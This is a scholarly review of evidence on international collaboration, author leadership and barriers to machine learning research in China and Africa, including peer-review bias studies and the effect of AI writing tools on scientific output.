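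These percentages also show how far joint work narrowed the gap. If the same papers make up 35.0 per cent of China's saliency and 17.5 per cent of America's, China's total must be half of America's. Without the joint papers in either total, China's would be 39 per cent of America's. Whole counting exaggerates the gain. If the two countries split the credit for each joint paper equally, China's total would be 45 per cent of America's.

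Across all the sciences, papers with American partners grew from 5.7 per cent of China's output in 2009 to 17.0 per cent in 2019, and from 20.4 to 36.0 per cent of its saliency. The average joint paper had more than four times the saliency of China's other papers in 2009, but less than three times in 2019. This may be because the early partnerships involved only China's best researchers, or because its other papers improved. In materials science, the United States, the richer partner, now benefits too. Joint papers with China made up 27.0 per cent of its output in 2019 and 34.3 per cent of its saliency.

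Mishra and Wang explain the benefit by *preferential attachment*, a theory of how networks grow. Newcomers to a network tend to link to members who already have many links. In the simplest version,

*probability that the next link goes to researcher i = k(i) / Σ k(j)*

Here *k(i)* is the number of links researcher *i* already has, such as citations, and the sum runs over all researchers. If a famous researcher has 90 citations and an unknown one has 10, the famous one can expect nine of the next ten. The unknown researcher's share stays at about 10 per cent, and the difference between them keeps growing. But if they write a paper together that gets 20 citations, each receives all 20. The unknown researcher then has 30 citations and the famous one 110, which raises the unknown researcher's share to 21 per cent.

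The same process can therefore preserve inequality between rivals and reduce it between partners. Mishra and Wang acknowledge that the process does not guarantee catching up. Citation counts may also overstate what the junior partner gains, since both authors get equal credit even if readers remember only the famous one.

### Whether the partners made the difference

Joint papers could get more citations even if collaboration had no effect, because American researchers may choose the strongest Chinese partners. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers write one paper each. Twenty are outstanding, and their papers get 20 citations each whoever they work with. The other 80 papers get five each. If ten of the outstanding researchers have American partners, the joint papers average 20 citations and the remaining 90 papers average 6.7. This threefold advantage is about the same as in Mishra and Wang's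 data.

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) tries to deal with this problem by matching, or comparing joint papers with otherwise similar ones. It measures impact by citations in the first two years after publication, and finds that both countries have always had more impact together than apart. Matching gives better evidence than a simple comparison of averages, but researchers can match papers only on what databases record, which doesn't include the quality of the idea.

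Some of the extra citations may come from having readers in two countries, since authors cite their compatriots more often, as Rungta and colleagues found in natural language processing. A paper from Beijing and Boston can attract readers in both countries, and would then be better known than a purely Chinese paper of the same quality.

Errors in the data also affect the result. Mishra and Wang's database counted Microsoft Research Asia, a Beijing laboratory, as American, so its papers with nearby universities were treated as international. The laboratory was one of the strongest in China, so these papers probably raised the joint papers' share of saliency more than their share of output. A paper with no foreign co-author could also count as international if one of its authors held posts in both countries. Mishra and Wang mention the laboratory problem but do not estimate its size.

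Many real partnerships followed researchers who had moved. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with others of similar career length, productivity and citations:

| Scientists now working in | Collaborated with the other country after moving from it (%) | Collaborated with it without having moved from it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 54.45 | 2.78 |
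| United States | 42.21 | 1.46 |

Among researchers who moved to China, collaboration with the United States fell from 57 per cent just after the move to about 36 per cent a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, collaboration with China rose from 45 to 51 per cent. A country may therefore lose less from emigration than its paper count suggests, if those who leave keep working with colleagues at home. This requires colleagues with the time and equipment to collaborate.

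### What China had besides partners

International collaboration explains much more of China's impact than of its paper count. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports that more than 70 per cent of China's AI papers had no foreign co-author, and concludes that foreign learning played a secondary role in China's growth. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined the ten countries that published most across all fields in the 2010s. It found that excluding joint papers with China reduced its partners' output by a larger proportion than China's. Mishra and Wang's own figures imply that China would have kept 84 per cent of its AI papers in 2019 without American partners.

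The domestic share may understate what China learned from abroad, because a researcher who trains in California and then publishes with colleagues in Shanghai adds to the domestic total. Foreign companies also trained people inside China, and co-authorship records don't show this training. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in 1998. Lee later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that develops openly available models.

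China also had money for research. AlShebli and colleagues cite research and development spending of $526 billion in China and $656 billion in the United States in 2019. The Chinese government also set targets for research output, and research spread well beyond a few elite universities. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counts 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. With so many capable institutions, China could choose its partners and keep working if they withdrew.

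A large community of Chinese researchers abroad made it easier for researchers in China to find partners. *International Scientific Collaboration of China* (2014) examined the corresponding authors on joint papers, who handle communication about a paper and are often its senior researchers. In English-speaking partner countries, more than 45 per cent of the foreign corresponding authors had Chinese ancestry, compared with about 30 per cent in countries such as Japan, Germany and France. India has a comparable advantage, but Laos and Malawi do not.

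Research capacity and collaboration grew together, so it is hard to tell which caused which. According to Stanford HAI, American and Chinese researchers work together more partly because both countries spend heavily on AI and publish a great deal. If so, China's growing capacity is a cause of its collaboration as well as a result. Jassem (2025), in *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, reports that the two countries produced more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. A poor country that signed the same agreements with American universities could not produce nearly as many.

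### Joint papers in Africa

African researchers write a much larger share of their papers with foreign partners than Chinese researchers do, although Mishra and Wang suggest that poorer countries may have fallen behind because they lacked collaborations like China's. *Machine Learning Research Trends in Africa* (Ezugwu, Oyelade and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,468 journal articles from 1993 to 2021 with at least one author at an African institution, and 1,819 of them (74 per cent) had authors in two or more countries. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* puts the international share of AI articles up to 2019 at about 41 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in China.

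Mishra and Wang could reply that the volume of collaboration matters more than its share. Africa produced 1,819 joint articles in almost three decades, while researchers in the United States and China wrote 46,000 together in one decade. But if volume is the measure, a shortage of joint papers is hard to distinguish from a shortage of researchers, because a university with two machine learning specialists cannot take part in many projects.

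A country can have a high share of internationally co-authored papers without being weak in research. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* reports that 75 per cent of British articles in that field had foreign co-authors, compared with 45 per cent of American and 26 per cent of Chinese ones. Small research communities look abroad because they have fewer specialists at home, and Britain is small compared with the United States. But British researchers could also write many papers without foreign partners, whereas in 28 of the 44 African countries with any machine learning articles in Ezugwu and colleagues' data, every article had a foreign co-author. Another ten African countries had no articles.

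The data undercount local research. Ezugwu and colleagues used an index of selective, mostly English-language journals and required "machine learning" or a close variant in the title, abstract or author keywords. They excluded most conference papers and articles in national journals that the index does not cover. A country with no articles of its own in this index may still have local researchers who publish elsewhere.

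Whole counting, in contrast, makes African output look larger. One article in the data, on the risk of death after surgery in patients with COVID-19, had 4,819 authors in 71 countries. It added one full article to each of nine African countries' totals, including that of Gabon, which had only four articles altogether. Under fractional counting, a country with one author on that paper would receive about 0.0002 of a credit.

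Joint papers can lower the ratio between two countries' paper counts without changing the difference. Suppose a rich country publishes 1,000 papers and a poor one 10, and they then write 20 more together. Whole counting gives them 1,020 and 30, so the ratio falls from 100 to 34 while the difference stays at 990. If the poor country supplied a quarter of the authors on each joint paper, fractional counting gives them 1,015 and 15, and the difference grows to 1,000. Both methods overstate the poor country's gain if its researchers wrote fewer papers of their own to make time for the joint ones.

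### Citations depend on the partner

The citation advantage in Africa was small. Joint articles averaged 12 citations and single-country articles 10, a difference of about a fifth. Averages also varied a great deal with the partner country:

| Partner country | Joint articles with Africa | Average citations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 431 | 15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 338 | 9.3 |
| United Kingdom | 295 | 14 |
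| China | 252 | 14 |
| France | 211 | 10 |
| India | 174 | 11 |
| Germany | 156 | 20 |

Articles with Saudi partners averaged slightly fewer citations than articles with no foreign partner. Those with French partners did no better, so a long-standing tie with a former colonial power evidently does not guarantee recognition. The average for articles with German partners is high largely because of one article with 683 citations. That article, on software for a common machine learning method, has one author in Germany and one with posts in Germany and South Africa. Without it, the German average would be about 16.

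These comparisons do not adjust for subject or publication year. African researchers published 1,035 of the 2,468 articles in 2021, and Ezugwu and colleagues counted citations only to the end of that year. If some partnerships grew later than others, their articles had less time to collect citations.

*A Comprehensive Study of Groundbreaking Machine Learning Research* (Ezugwu, Greeff and Ho, 2023) examined machine learning articles with at least 100 citations. The 1,672 articles with international co-authors averaged 268 citations, slightly fewer than the average of 294 for the 2,460 articles from single countries. The study left out articles with fewer than 100 citations, so it does not show that collaboration lowers citations. Foreign partners might help many ordinary papers reach 100 citations without helping the best ones reach 1,000. Egypt had 25 of the articles in the study, the most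 in Africa, and the United States had 1,932.

*The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt, 2025) covers 3.17 million international papers from 1990 to 2021. About 90 per cent had at least one author working in the United States, the European Union or China. Collaborations between one of these three and any other country averaged 25.8 citations per paper, compared with 15.3 for papers involving none of the three. The medians were much closer, at 6 and 4.

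The gain of ten citations per paper from working with an American, European or Chinese partner may not extend to poor countries, because the most frequent partners of the three were rich: Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. Countries with low scores on the Human Development Index appeared on only 3 per cent of the papers that joined the three with other countries. Those papers averaged 19.2 citations, compared with 26.0 for the rest. Even the 19.2 average may be inflated, because Gómez-Espés and colleagues classified countries by their score in the year of publication. India was still in the low group in 2000, so the group includes many older Indian papers that have had decades to collect citations.

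The sample also contains no domestic papers, so it cannot show what the same researchers would have achieved alone. Gómez-Espés and colleagues suggest that the three spread good research practice, because journals had retracted 0.04 per cent of the papers they wrote with other countries, compared with 0.12 per cent of papers without them. The difference could also arise if careful researchers are more likely to find partners in Europe or the United States.

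### Who works with whom

Most research in natural language processing is still domestic. Rungta and colleagues could identify a country for about 56,000 papers, and only one in eight had authors in more than one country. North America had 2,003 joint papers with Europe and 1,525 with Asia. Africa and South America had very few joint papers with any other continent, and more of these were with Europe and Asia than with North America.

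Collaboration also became more concentrated. Rungta and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a region works equally with all the others and approaches 1 if it works with only one. Between 2000 and 2021, the coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. They call this a decrease in collaboration, but the coefficient does not measure how much a region collaborates. It would rise if Africa's joint papers with Europe went from 10 to 100 and those with South America from 5 to 10, even though Africa would be collaborating more with both.

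*Connecting Scientometrics* (Porter and Hook, 2021) gives figures by income group for all fields combined. It covers international papers from 2010 to 2020 and divides the credit among authors. Each row of the table shows where one group's foreign partners worked.

| Share of international collaboration (%) | With low-income | With lower-middle | With upper-middle | With high-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
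| Low-income countries | 2.9 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 69.5 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 0.9 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 73.9 |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 0.4 | 5.3 | 16.6 | 77.7 |
| High-income countries | 0.3 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 83.7 |

High-income countries supplied 69.5 per cent of low-income countries' foreign collaboration and an even larger share of one another's. Most of the world's researchers work in rich countries, so every income group finds most of its partners there. The relationship is unequal because it matters much more to low-income countries, which accounted for only 0.3 per cent of rich countries' collaboration. If a joint programme between Malawi and Britain ended, Malawi could lose a large part of its research, with little effect on Britain's.

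*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that China had recently overtaken the United States as the main partner of fourteen EU members in two-country papers in computer science and engineering. Saudi Arabia, China and India are all among Africa's six most frequent partners, so much of the continent's collaboration is within the Global South. Saudi Arabia's total is probably high partly because many Egyptian academics work there.

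*Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research* (AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied 2.2 million AI papers and found that Eastern cities worked with each other far more often than with Western ones. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) sorts countries by whether they drew closer to China, the United States or both between 2000 and 2021. It covers only the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, so it leaves out the poorest countries, which have the narrowest choice of partners.

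### Visitors, data and author order

In what critics call *parachute research*, researchers from a rich country collect data in a poorer one, analyse it at home and publish the results with little local involvement. Local colleagues may have arranged access, obtained permits and labelled the data, but they get a minor place in the author list or none. In machine learning, the researchers may not need to travel. A team in Boston could receive 10,000 X-rays from a hospital in Malawi, pay local doctors to label them and train its model in the United States. If the hospital has nobody who can train models, it will still depend on outsiders for its next project.

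Author order gives some evidence of who leads a collaboration. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised it. Of the 44 African countries with machine learning articles, 14 had never supplied a first author and 10 had never supplied a corresponding author. The Democratic Republic of the Congo took part in 11 articles but supplied no first or corresponding author.

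The next table covers the ten African countries with the most articles. The percentages come from Ezugwu and colleagues' rounded figures and are approximate.

| Country | Articles | First author in the country (%) | Citations per joint article | Citations per article with a first author in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 777 | 44 | 14 | 11 |
| South Africa | 562 | 48 | 14 | 12 |
| Morocco | 215 | 71 | 5.8 | 10 |
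| Algeria | 209 | 77 | 13 | 10 |
| Tunisia | 202 | 62 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Nigeria | 143 | 36 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Ethiopia | 86 | 27 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Kenya | 78 | 27 | 14 | 5.8 |
| Ghana | 63 | 43 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Tanzania | 44 | 16 | 12 | 4.9 |

Researchers in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia led most of the articles they took part in, while those in Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania led few. In Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Tanzania, joint articles had far more citations than the articles that local researchers led, so much of these countries' recognition came from articles whose first author was based elsewhere. Morocco's first-authored articles averaged more citations than its joint articles, largely because one survey of explainable AI by two Moroccan researchers had 675 citations. Without that survey, the average for first-authored articles would fall from 10 to about 6, roughly the same as for joint articles.

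Judging by the country totals, about 1,250 of the 2,468 articles had a first author in Africa. These must include nearly all the 649 single-country articles, so about 600 of the 1,819 joint articles, or a third, had a first author in Africa. By contrast, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* reports that Chinese researchers have been first authors on more than half of China's joint AI papers since 2000, and on over 75 per cent of those with American and European partners since 2018.

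The first author of a paper does not always lead the project. A doctoral student in Nairobi may write the code and the paper for a project that a professor in London conceived and funded. Some theoretical papers list authors alphabetically. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of leadership in scientific teams, notes that first and last authors usually contribute most to a paper's ideas, but that middle authors increasingly do too, so it treats them as possible leaders as well.

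A minor author position can also be fair. If researchers in London designed a study and a colleague in Lusaka supplied a small part of the data, the author order may reflect what each of them did. But the order could be the same if the colleague had done half the work. Author order also misses the worst cases, in which visiting researchers give local researchers no authorship at all. The country then does not appear on the paper, so Ezugwu and colleagues would not have found it. Dahdouh-Guebas et al. found that most papers on research done in the least developed countries had no local authors, though their study is more than twenty years old and covers other sciences.

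### Leadership in teams with China

Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024), in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, used a model to estimate who led almost six million papers, each by authors in two regions of the world. They trained it on about 84,000 papers that state what each author did, counting as leaders those who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote the work. The model used features such as career length, earlier citations and the rank of the author's institution, but not the order of authors in the paper under study.

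In 2010, about 30 per cent of the leaders in US–Chinese teams worked in China. By 2023, 45 per cent did, and Wu and colleagues expect the two countries to have equal numbers in 2027 or 2028. In AI, they expect this before 2030. But China also supplies many of the other team members, so they calculated a second measure:

*lead premium = share of leaders − share of other team members*

If China supplied 45 per cent of the leaders and 60 per cent of the others, its lead premium would be −15 percentage points. By this measure, China would not reach parity with the United States until after 2087. The forecast extends a straight line far beyond 14 years of data, so the date is unreliable. The large difference between the two measures is more informative. China has produced many leaders, but a Chinese member of a US–Chinese team is still less likely to lead than an American one.

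The model probably undercounts leaders from less famous institutions. Because it uses earlier citations and institutional rank, it will tend to classify a well-known professor as the leader even if a newcomer had the idea. In a test on papers with known roles, about 30% of the people it identified as leaders had not led, and it missed about 30% of those who had. Wu and colleagues also included only journal articles, which leaves out papers from the leading machine learning conferences.

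Wu and colleagues found that China supplied more of the leaders in joint research teams than its poorer partner countries did. The study covered countries that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure, and that were poorer than China in 2010, including Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Vietnam. By 2023, researchers in these countries were writing about 7,500 papers a year with Chinese colleagues, across all fields.

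A researcher in Addis Ababa may therefore move from a minor role in an American project to a minor role in a Chinese one. Training could eventually change this. China's government budgeted more than 32 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) between 2012 and 2024 to support foreign students in China, and a growing share of its students from Belt and Road countries came from the poorer ones. Wu and colleagues present this partly as a way for China to gain more Chinese team leaders, since its researchers can more easily lead teams with less experienced partners. Whether the students' home countries also gain leaders depends on how many return and find the money and equipment to start projects there.

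## Experiments and natural experiments on barriers to research

A researcher in Addis Ababa who seldom leads joint projects may lack training, equipment, money or recognition, and paper counts cannot separate these causes. An experiment can separate them by changing one and keeping the rest constant. In a *natural experiment*, a new rule or outside event, rather than an experimenter, makes the change. Most research of this kind covers either machine learning or poorer countries, but not both. Two recent studies touch on both, but one sorts countries into very broad groups and the other tests AI models instead of human reviewers.

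### The same abstract from another country

The clearest test of prejudice based on a study's country of origin comes from medicine. In *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research*, Harris and colleagues (2017) asked 347 clinicians in England to rate the same research abstracts twice, with a different apparent source each time. Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, reports that the abstracts seemed to come once from Harvard or Freiburg and once from Addis Ababa or Mzuzu, in Malawi, with a month between the two ratings. The clinicians believed they were taking part in a survey on speed reading, and only three noticed the switch.

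The apparent source made no significant difference to how the clinicians rated the strength of the evidence. But they scored abstracts labelled as coming from the poorer countries about 25 per cent lower on relevance and on whether they would recommend them to a colleague. When an abstract carried an Oxford label both times, its scores did not change.

Harris and colleagues call this unconscious bias, but part of it could be a reasonable guess, since an English doctor might expect research from Malawi to concern different patients. Of the 551 clinicians who rated the first abstract, 204 never rated the second. The clinicians also were not deciding what to publish. Smith suggests that bias has less effect on ratings of the strength of evidence, because there are clear criteria for judging it. If the same is true in machine learning, prejudice would affect scores for a paper's significance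 more than scores for its soundness.

Two members of the team also gave 321 health professionals and researchers a test of how quickly they paired countries with words such as "credible" or "worthless". Four-fifths associated rich countries with good research at least slightly. When asked directly, 58 per cent disagreed that poor countries were as likely as rich ones to produce good research. That answer may reflect a belief about resources more than prejudice, and the word test did not measure how participants judge papers.

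Evidence from other fields is less clear. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) note in *Need or Reputation?* that evidence of bias by country or institution in peer evaluation is sometimes weak.

### Hiding authors' names

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, fields close to machine learning. They sent each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. They then tested which papers did better with the reviewers who saw names, controlling for the other two reviewers' scores.

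| Feature of the paper | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05–2.53 |
| Author at a top university | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71–1.86 |
| From the United States | 1.01 | 0.66–1.55 |

A paper with a 25 per cent chance of a positive review would have about a 34 per cent chance with a top university's name on it, and 41 per cent with a top company's. Coming from the United States made no detectable difference. However, the interval for that estimate is wide, and the comparison group combines papers from Germany and China with any from Ethiopia, so the experiment does not test prejudice against poorer countries.

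The effect of prestige may also be smaller than estimated. Pairs of reviewers who could not see names agreed only weakly about the same paper (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a poor measure of its quality. If top universities submit better papers, the estimated effect of prestige will include some of that difference in quality, even if reviewers ignored the names.

Seeing authors' names also led reviewers to volunteer for 22 per cent fewer papers and to favour those from top universities and companies. A good paper from an unknown university might therefore go to a reviewer with little interest in its subject.

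Hiding authors' names does not always help outsiders. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without names. Foreign authors and those at middle-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* put 530 conference submissions through both systems and found only 40 per cent overlap between the top-rated papers, partly because of noise in the reviewing.

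ICLR created a natural experiment in machine learning when it began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) compares the years before and after the change. The study covered 5,027 papers, according to *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), and scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the change. Information Matters' summary, *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), calls the effect weaker than one would hope and adds that reviewers disagreed more once they could not see names. ICLR was also growing quickly, so its papers and reviewers changed over the same period.

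These conference studies concern prestige, not national income. A preference for famous names would hurt universities in poor countries, since few of them rank near the top, but it would also hurt little-known universities in rich countries such as Germany.

### Borderline papers at ICLR

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose reviewer scores were borderline, leaving the decision to a senior reviewer called an area chair. Area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with the same scores that had one. Almost all the difference came from papers already posted as preprints under their authors' names, where the gap was 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the rest. Hiding names therefore seems to work when no preprint has revealed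 them.

This gap alone does not prove prejudice, because an area chair may notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tracked how the papers did later. As in the earlier comparison of Indian and American papers, if some groups are held to a higher standard, their papers should do better than others with the same scores, among both accepted and rejected papers.

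They applied this test to institutional prestige, gender and country. For country, they compared "WEIRD" places (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) with all others. They ran 27 tests of citations, originality and eventual place of publication. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference that matched a gap in acceptance. Any citation difference by country that would suggest a higher bar was probably no more than 0.06 standard deviations.

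This is much better evidence than average citations, because it compares papers that were close to the acceptance line. It is still weak evidence about the poorest countries, since China probably supplied a large share of the non-WEIRD papers. Like the earlier comparison, it would miss prejudice that readers share. It also would not detect area chairs who used a university's name as an accurate guide to quality, a practice that hiding names is meant to prevent.

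Unlike NeurIPS, ICLR publishes the submissions it rejects, so researchers could use its public records to calculate acceptance rates by country.

### AI models as reviewers

The most direct test involving both machine learning papers and African universities used AI models instead of human reviewers. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, changing only the author's name and affiliation. Eight of the assigned universities were highly ranked, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. The other eight included the University of Lagos, the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and Midlands State University in Zimbabwe.

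Most ratings did not change, but when they did, every model favoured the highly ranked group more often. With one of Google's Gemini models, adding a highly ranked university moved 16.7 per cent of rejected papers above the acceptance line, compared with 10.3 per cent for a lower-ranked one. In one review, the model wrote that the Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

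The lower-ranked group also contained two American universities and a German one, so the overall result is about rank, not poverty. A comparison of Gondar and Savannah State University in Georgia, using the same data, could separate the two. ICLR hides affiliations from its reviewers, so the result applies mainly to journals and conferences that show them.

AlDahoul and colleagues asked five AI models to play a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people. The three large models favoured people from the Global South, especially from low-income countries, while the two small ones favoured people from the Global North. Every model granted the request when only one person asked, so the preferences appeared only when the model had to choose between people, as a conference with limited places does.

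### Free access to journals

For decades, universities in poor countries could rarely afford journal subscriptions. In *Does Online Access Promote Research in Developing Countries?*, Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck (2020) studied OARE, a programme that gives institutions in these countries free access to more than 11,500 environmental science journals. They used a difference-in-difference-in-differences method to examine research output in five developing countries.

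An invented example shows how such a method works. A university that joins the programme goes from 10 environmental papers a year to 16, while one that does not join goes from 10 to 12, so the first gains four more. But if the first also gains three more papers than the second in chemistry, which the programme does not cover, it was probably improving anyway, and only one of the four extra environmental papers can be credited to free access.

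An earlier version of the study, covering 18,955 articles from 798 institutions, found that free access increased output. The published version adds that productive institutions gained more and the least productive barely benefited. Free access may therefore widen gaps within a country while helping the country as a whole. Institutions chose whether to register, so those that did may have been more ambitious from the start.

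The direct benefit would be small in machine learning, where most important papers are already free to read. The unevenness of the benefit is more likely to apply to machine learning, because free code and downloadable models are also most useful to groups with the staff and equipment to work with them.

Researchers without a subscription can also email an author for a copy. AlDahoul and colleagues describe a field experiment in which the requester's apparent race affected responses to requests for paywalled articles, while the requester's institution mattered more for datasets. The finding on datasets may be more relevant to machine learning, which depends heavily on data.

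### Language models and the cost of writing in English

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made help with written English cheap almost everywhere at once. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million preprints posted up to June 2024. It used the first abstract that a program flagged as AI-assisted to estimate when each researcher began writing with a language model, and compared these researchers' output with that of similar researchers who had no flagged abstracts.

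Output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which covers mostly social science. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the increases were 88.9 and 46.2 per cent.

The team excluded the core AI subjects so that the field's rapid growth would not distort the estimates, and its Asian group combines Japan and Singapore with Cambodia and Nepal. The results therefore do not cover machine learning, and they are not specific to poorer countries.

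Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the dating method can produce a gain where none exists. Suppose a researcher averages one paper a month and a program flags 20 per cent of papers at random. The month before the first flag must contain no flagged papers, and such months tend to be unproductive, averaging 0.8 papers. Later months average one paper again, so output seems to rise by 25 per cent although nothing has changed. In general, if the program flags a share *p* of papers,

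*apparent rise = 1 / (1 − p) − 1*

Renault and colleagues then replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Output seemed to rise by about 45 per cent after a researcher first used one of these words, slightly more than the 43 per cent they found with the detector.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but show that it does not explain the whole association. Their most cautious comparison still gives a gain of about 7 per cent. Another, which compares the same people's output in early 2022 and early 2024, gives 17 to 25 per cent but cannot rule out the effects of other changes over those two years. They do not claim that language models caused the gains. The association is probably real, but much smaller than first reported.

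The regional differences are less certain than the overall gain, and the reply does not retest them. The formula gives a false rise of 11 per cent for a group with 10 per cent of its papers flagged, and 33 per cent for a group with 25 per cent flagged. If Asian researchers use language models more than others do, the method will exaggerate their gains more.

Researchers in countries where fewer people speak good English probably do use AI writing tools more, at least in medicine. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…*, analysed more than two million biomedical papers. They estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where far more people speak good English. The share also rose more at lower-ranked institutions. Researchers whose use grew most published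 slightly more, which modestly narrowed the difference in output between English-speaking and other countries.

### Whether the gains reach poor countries

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed 107,418 social scientists and counted journal articles instead of preprints. By 2025, researchers whose writing showed signs of AI help were publishing 72 per cent more than similar researchers whose writing did not. The figure was 97 per cent in countries whose languages are far from English and 57 per cent in English-speaking ones. In a check that identified AI users only from single-authored papers, the overall gain fell to 52 per cent.

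The linguistically distant countries include Malawi, Mali, Niger and Rwanda, but also Japan, South Korea, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. The countries with larger research systems probably account for most of the result. A low-income country where universities teach in English, such as Uganda, would not necessarily gain as much.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that low- and middle-income economies were modestly better represented among AI-assisted biomedical papers. This could mean that language models helped more researchers in these economies to publish, or only that those who already published used the tools more.

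The gains are clearer in volume than in quality. Filimonovic and colleagues found that researchers in linguistically distant countries published in journals that ranked only about 2 per cent higher on average. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 230,000 articles in which authors in the Global South adopted AI writing tools more readily, but Western authors still received more citations.

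One result from machine learning comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who studied 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. More complex prose was associated with higher review scores in papers without signs of AI help, but with lower scores in papers with them. Polished English is no longer a sign of careful research. The team warns that editors and reviewers may rely more on famous names instead, which would undo some of the gains that researchers in poorer countries made from better English.

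Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy report that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it, so a ban does not create the group without access that would make for a cleaner natural experiment. According to Filimonovic and colleagues, later work by Bao found that ChatGPT-assisted preprints attracted more views and downloads but did not receive more citations or appear in better journals.

Changes since 2022 may also continue older trends. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most pre-2023 trends continued with few detectable breaks. One exception was in computer science, where the growth of co-author teams sped up significantly in Asia.

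### Meeting in person

The effect of conferences is hard to measure because successful researchers attend more of them. A fairer comparison became possible in 2012, when Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting shortly before it began. The economists Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared the cancelled meeting with a similar conference that went ahead, and found that the cancellation reduced later co-authorship among people who had planned to attend.

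The study covers political scientists, mostly in rich countries. The loss could be larger for a machine learning researcher in Kampala, who has fewer other chances to meet partners, or smaller if that researcher lacks the time or equipment for a joint project.

Visa refusals create a similar barrier, which conference organisers can partly avoid by choosing a different host country. Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018 and in Vancouver in 2019. These cases show that the barrier exists, but they don't measure how much research it prevents.

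A study could estimate how visa refusals affect research by comparing applicants whose visa officers were strict with those whose officers were lenient. If applicants reach officers more or less at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, and any later difference in their papers or collaborators would come from the refusals. Simply comparing refused applicants with successful ones would be misleading, because officers are more likely to refuse people without a secure job or savings, who may publish less anyway.

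### An experiment on compute and grants

None of these studies changes how much compute or money researchers have, although both are very scarce in poorer countries. Funders could test the effect of grants by following applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, since the two groups should be almost equally good. AlDahoul and colleagues cite evidence that winning funding early leads to more funding later, regardless of merit, so a small first grant might have a large effect on a career.

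Allocating compute by lottery would be fairer and more informative than giving it to the strongest applicants. Suppose 400 teams in low- and lower-middle-income countries apply. A funder could randomly give 100 teams compute, 100 an engineer's salary, 100 both and 100 neither. At the earlier price of $2,400 a run, ten runs for each of the 200 teams with compute would cost $4.8 million.

The funder would have to choose the measure of success carefully. If 5 per cent of teams with neither form of help had a paper accepted at a leading conference within three years, and 15 per cent of those with compute alone did, 100 teams in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If compute raised the figure only to 8 per cent, the funder would need about 1,000 teams in each group. The funder could detect smaller effects sooner by counting completed experiments, submissions and papers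 led by local authors.

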